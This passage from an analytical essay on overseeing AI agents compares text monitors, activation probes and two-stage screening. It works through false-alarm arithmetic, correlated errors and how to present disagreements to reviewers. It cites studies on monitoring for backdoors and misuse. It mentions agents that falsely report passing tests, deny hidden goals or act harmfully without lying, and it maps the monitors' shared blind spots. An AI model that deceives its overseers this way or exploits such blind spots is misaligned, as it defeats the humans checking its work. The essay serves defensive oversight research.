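The transcripts in METR's investigation had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 tool calls. The estimates showed that many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, which no single transcript would have shown. METR concluded that something outside the agents had probably stopped them, since it had not seen them discuss running out of budget at the same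 time.

There is very little direct evidence that timing can reveal deception by a language model. Fayyazi and colleagues measured how long their monitors took, but did not test whether an agent's delays predicted violations or false reports. METR used times to reconstruct events, not to judge honesty. A proper test would compare lies with honest answers of the same length and difficulty, on the same hardware and under the same load. Until researchers run such a test, an unusual delay is a reason to check the server and token count before suspecting the model.

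## Whether two channels together catch more than one

An overseer can use several channels at once, but most comparisons only test which one is better. A second channel helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first, and measuring each channel's accuracy separately doesn't show whether it does.

Suppose a company has 100,000 runs, 100 of them bad. Its text monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The company adds a probe that catches 94% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones, the rates Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on identical denials. The company could then act only when both monitors flag a run, or whenever either does.

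| Rule | Bad runs caught | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if half the text monitor's also trip the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 80 | 999 | 999 |
| Probe alone | 94 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Both must flag | 75 | 30 | 500 |
| Either may flag | 99 | about 3,970 | about 3,500 |

If the monitors' errors are independent, both monitors will flag the same run in 75% of the bad runs (0.80 × 0.94), but in only 0.03% of the 99,900 harmless ones (0.01 × 0.03). If a flag from either monitor is enough to trigger action, the only bad runs missed are those that both monitors miss, about 1% of them (0.20 × 0.06).

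The last column shows the result when the monitors are wrong about the same harmless runs, which could easily happen. For example, an agent that writes fake phishing emails for a company's staff training may look suspicious in the text, and its activations may also resemble those of a lie. Requiring both monitors to flag a run still removes half of the text monitor's false alarms, but 500 remain instead of 30.

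A less accurate monitor can therefore be a better one to pair with the text monitor. Suppose a third monitor has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, both worse than the probe's, but its errors are unrelated to the text monitor's. If both the text monitor and the third monitor must flag a run, they catch 68 bad runs with 50 false alarms. Pairing the text monitor with the probe instead catches seven more bad runs but adds 450 false alarms, because the two share errors.

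Shared misses matter less in this example because the probe misses only six of the 100 bad runs. Together, the probe and the text monitor catch between 94 and 100, depending on how many of those six the text monitor catches.

### Measuring shared errors

To measure the overlap, researchers can run both monitors on the same labelled runs and count their errors, keeping harmless and bad runs separate. Among harmless runs, they compare the share that both monitors flag with the share expected from independent errors. They can also calculate the correlation φ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide:

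φ = (*p*<sub>both</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two monitors' false positive rates, and *p*<sub>both</sub> is the share of harmless runs that both monitors flag. In the example with shared errors, φ is only about 0.28, although there are 17 times as many joint false alarms as independence would predict. When errors are rare, a modest correlation can greatly increase the number of joint false alarms, so that number is more informative than φ.

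Measuring how much the two monitors' false alarms overlap takes many harmless runs. In 1,000 such runs, an overseer would expect five joint false alarms if half the text monitor's errors were shared, and 0.3 if the two monitors' errors were independent. That difference may be enough to notice a large overlap. But if the errors were independent, even 10,000 runs would contain only about three joint false alarms, too few for a precise estimate.

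The separate counts are necessary because two monitors may also agree because both recognise the same bad runs. Koran and colleagues built panels from monitors that agreed as little as possible. A later paper, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), tested 24 language models on programs that sometimes contained a backdoor. Across the 276 pairs of models, agreement on the backdoored programs barely predicted how much a pair improved on its better member (a rank correlation of 0.05). Weak monitors often disagreed because they were wrong in different places.

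No panel that Jha chose using these correlations beat the best single monitor on new data. But 94.6% of Koran and colleagues' varied five-monitor panels beat one call to a stronger model at about the same cost. The results are compatible, because in both studies panels helped most when their members were weak. All these monitors read only text, so the studies don't show how often a text monitor and a probe raise the same false alarms.

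Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one collection of benchmarks, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate isn't useful for comparing yes-or-no monitors, because two that are both wrong always give the same answer.

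People may be more useful partners for a model than another model is, because their errors may overlap less with the model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation (φ) of 0.41 between human and model errors on safety-related questions, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But actual rules for choosing between people and models did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining human and AI judgements also barely helped in Xu and colleagues' study.

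### Screening everything cheaply

Two-stage monitoring requires two monitors to agree without running both on everything. A monitor that uses little compute screens every run, and one that uses more reads only the runs the first flags. In the example, the probe would flag 3,091 runs, 94 of them bad. The text monitor would then flag the same 75 bad runs as before, while reading about 3% of all runs.

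The text monitor never receives the six bad runs that the probe missed, so the probe should have a low threshold. Suppose a lower threshold lets the probe catch 99 bad runs while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. The text monitor would then check about 10,100 runs and, if the errors were still independent, catch 79 bad runs with about 100 false alarms.

If the first stage costs *a* per run, the second costs *b*, and the first passes on a share *f* of runs, the average cost is *a* + *fb*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems, which check conversations with Anthropic's models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the earlier system, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of conversations. If the second stage costs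 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, most of it from the first stage.

A probe takes almost no extra compute as a first stage because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues' newer system screens every conversation with a probe and passes about 5.5% to the second stage. This reduces average compute to about 0.055 of what running the second stage on every conversation would take, consistent with the eightfold reduction they report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute for the whole system at about 1%.

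In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Out of 100,000 requests, it would send about 5,500 to the second stage and refuse 50. The final score at the second stage still includes the probe, with a weight of 55% to the text classifier's 45%.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide direct evidence that probes and text classifiers make different errors. Across about 7,000 conversations, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier let fewer harmful answers through than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for these combinations using the test data, so the gains may be smaller on other data. They measured the correlation on attempts to obtain harmful answers, so it doesn't show how many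 false alarms the monitors share on ordinary requests.

A monitor that is too inaccurate to make the final decision can still be a good first stage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. But probes need only about a millionth of the compute used by language models with similar overall accuracy.

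McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with middling probe scores to a language model, then averaged the two scores. Even a small model that was less accurate than the probe improved the result, which suggests the two made different mistakes. Adding the probe to the strongest monitor saved money but did not improve its best accuracy.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so a middling score was a reasonable sign of a doubtful case. But if only one run in 1,000 is bad, almost every run in the middle of the ranking is harmless, and an overseer would do better to forward the runs with the highest scores.

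In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe cleared requests that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one and passed the rest to a language model. The table compares the errors of their chosen probe with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Type of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
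|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests within very long text | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful requests that develop over several messages | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Neither the probe nor Flash was better at everything. On a combined error measure that gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, the probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. Using the probe for most cases and Flash for about 8% brought the error below that of either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

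In all three studies, a capable reader could usually find the danger in the text. The studies are good evidence that probes can make monitoring cheaper and correct some of a text monitor's mistakes, but they did not test whether probes catch an agent that is hiding something.

### False alarms and false assurance

The number of runs that people can review limits how many false alarms an overseer can accept, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) chooses thresholds on this basis. Suppose the company's reviewers can read 200 flagged runs. The text monitor alone would flag 1,079. Requiring both monitors to agree would reduce that to about 105 if their errors were independent, but only to about 575 if the second monitor also raised half of the text monitor's false alarms.

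Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common bad runs are:

precision = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*q*]

Here *π* is the share of runs that are bad, *r* is recall and *q* is the false positive rate. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and the detector's precision was at least 97%. With a recall of 63% and a false positive rate of 10%, it would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

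The workload also depends on whether reviewers read only the flagged step or the whole run after an alarm. In Raghav's tests of agents under pressure to reveal a secret, 24% of the model calls that the probe flagged were real leaks. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of runs would contain at least one flag. In fact, 59% did, because flags clustered in the same runs.

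Adding channels can therefore overwhelm reviewers. If the company investigated every run that either monitor flagged, reviewers would have to read more than 4,000 runs, which would take about 200 hours at three minutes each. They would spend most of that time clearing harmless runs, just as the imagined polygraph screening flagged loyal employees. Extra channels can also give false assurance if several monitors miss the same problem and managers treat the lack of flags as proof of safety.

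Both problems are smaller if a channel helps people decide what to read instead of replacing their reading. Suppose reviewers have time for 500 runs. If they chose at random from all 100,000, they would have about a 39% chance of seeing any bad runs. They would expect to see about 15 bad runs if they chose at random from those the probe flagged. The probe wouldn't add to their workload, and it could also point them to the suspicious part of a long transcript.

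Reading some runs at random is still worthwhile because it can uncover problems that no monitor detects, but it can't provide much assurance about rare ones. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find nothing wrong, the remaining 96,000 or so could still plausibly contain more than 500 bad runs.

Large-scale monitoring can produce a manageable number of alarms. OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor caught every problem that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many problems both missed.

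### What reviewers should see when channels disagree

A disagreement between monitors is usually a false alarm. In the example, the runs divide as follows:

| Flagged by | Bad runs | Harmless runs if errors are independent | Harmless runs with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 75 | 30 | 500 |
| Probe only | 19 | 2,967 | 2,498 |
| Text monitor only | 5 | 969 | 500 |
| Neither | 1 | 95,934 | 96,403 |

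At most about 1% of the runs flagged by only one monitor are bad. Reviewers should know this, or they may assume that every disagreement between the monitors reveals a bad run. But the company shouldn't ignore the runs that only the probe flagged, because the 19 bad ones among them are the reason for having the probe. It could start with the runs that have the highest probe scores, or test them further.

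Showing reviewers a monitor's conclusion can make them less likely to correct it. Shi and colleagues found that groups of three people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Groups that saw up to three of Sonnet's suggested answers, with reasons, were right on 20.6%. The groups with suggestions did better where Sonnet was right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that reviewers can correct fewer of a monitor's errors even when overall accuracy stays about the same.

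Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict may work better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check factual statements that an AI system was unsure about. Quotations and search results raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning made people rely too much on the AI. The evidence no longer helped after people had more practice, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

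Neither study tested probe scores, but both give reasons to show reviewers the relevant records first and ask for a judgement before revealing any monitor's verdict. The most useful records depend on which channel raised the alarm:

- **Only the probe flags a statement.** The reviewer should see the statement next to any tool results or log entries that bear on it. For "All tests pass", these would include "1 skipped" and the edit to the settings file. For a denial of a hidden goal, the reviewer may have to order further tests of the model.
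- **Only the text monitor flags an action.** The reviewer should see the action, the instructions and any record of permission. A quiet probe doesn't clear the agent, because an agent can do something harmful without saying anything it believes to be false.
- **The environment log contradicts the transcript.** The reviewer should see both entries with their times, and should know whether the agent could have edited the log. If it couldn't, the log is the better evidence of what happened, as it was for the false reports in CAPE-Bench.
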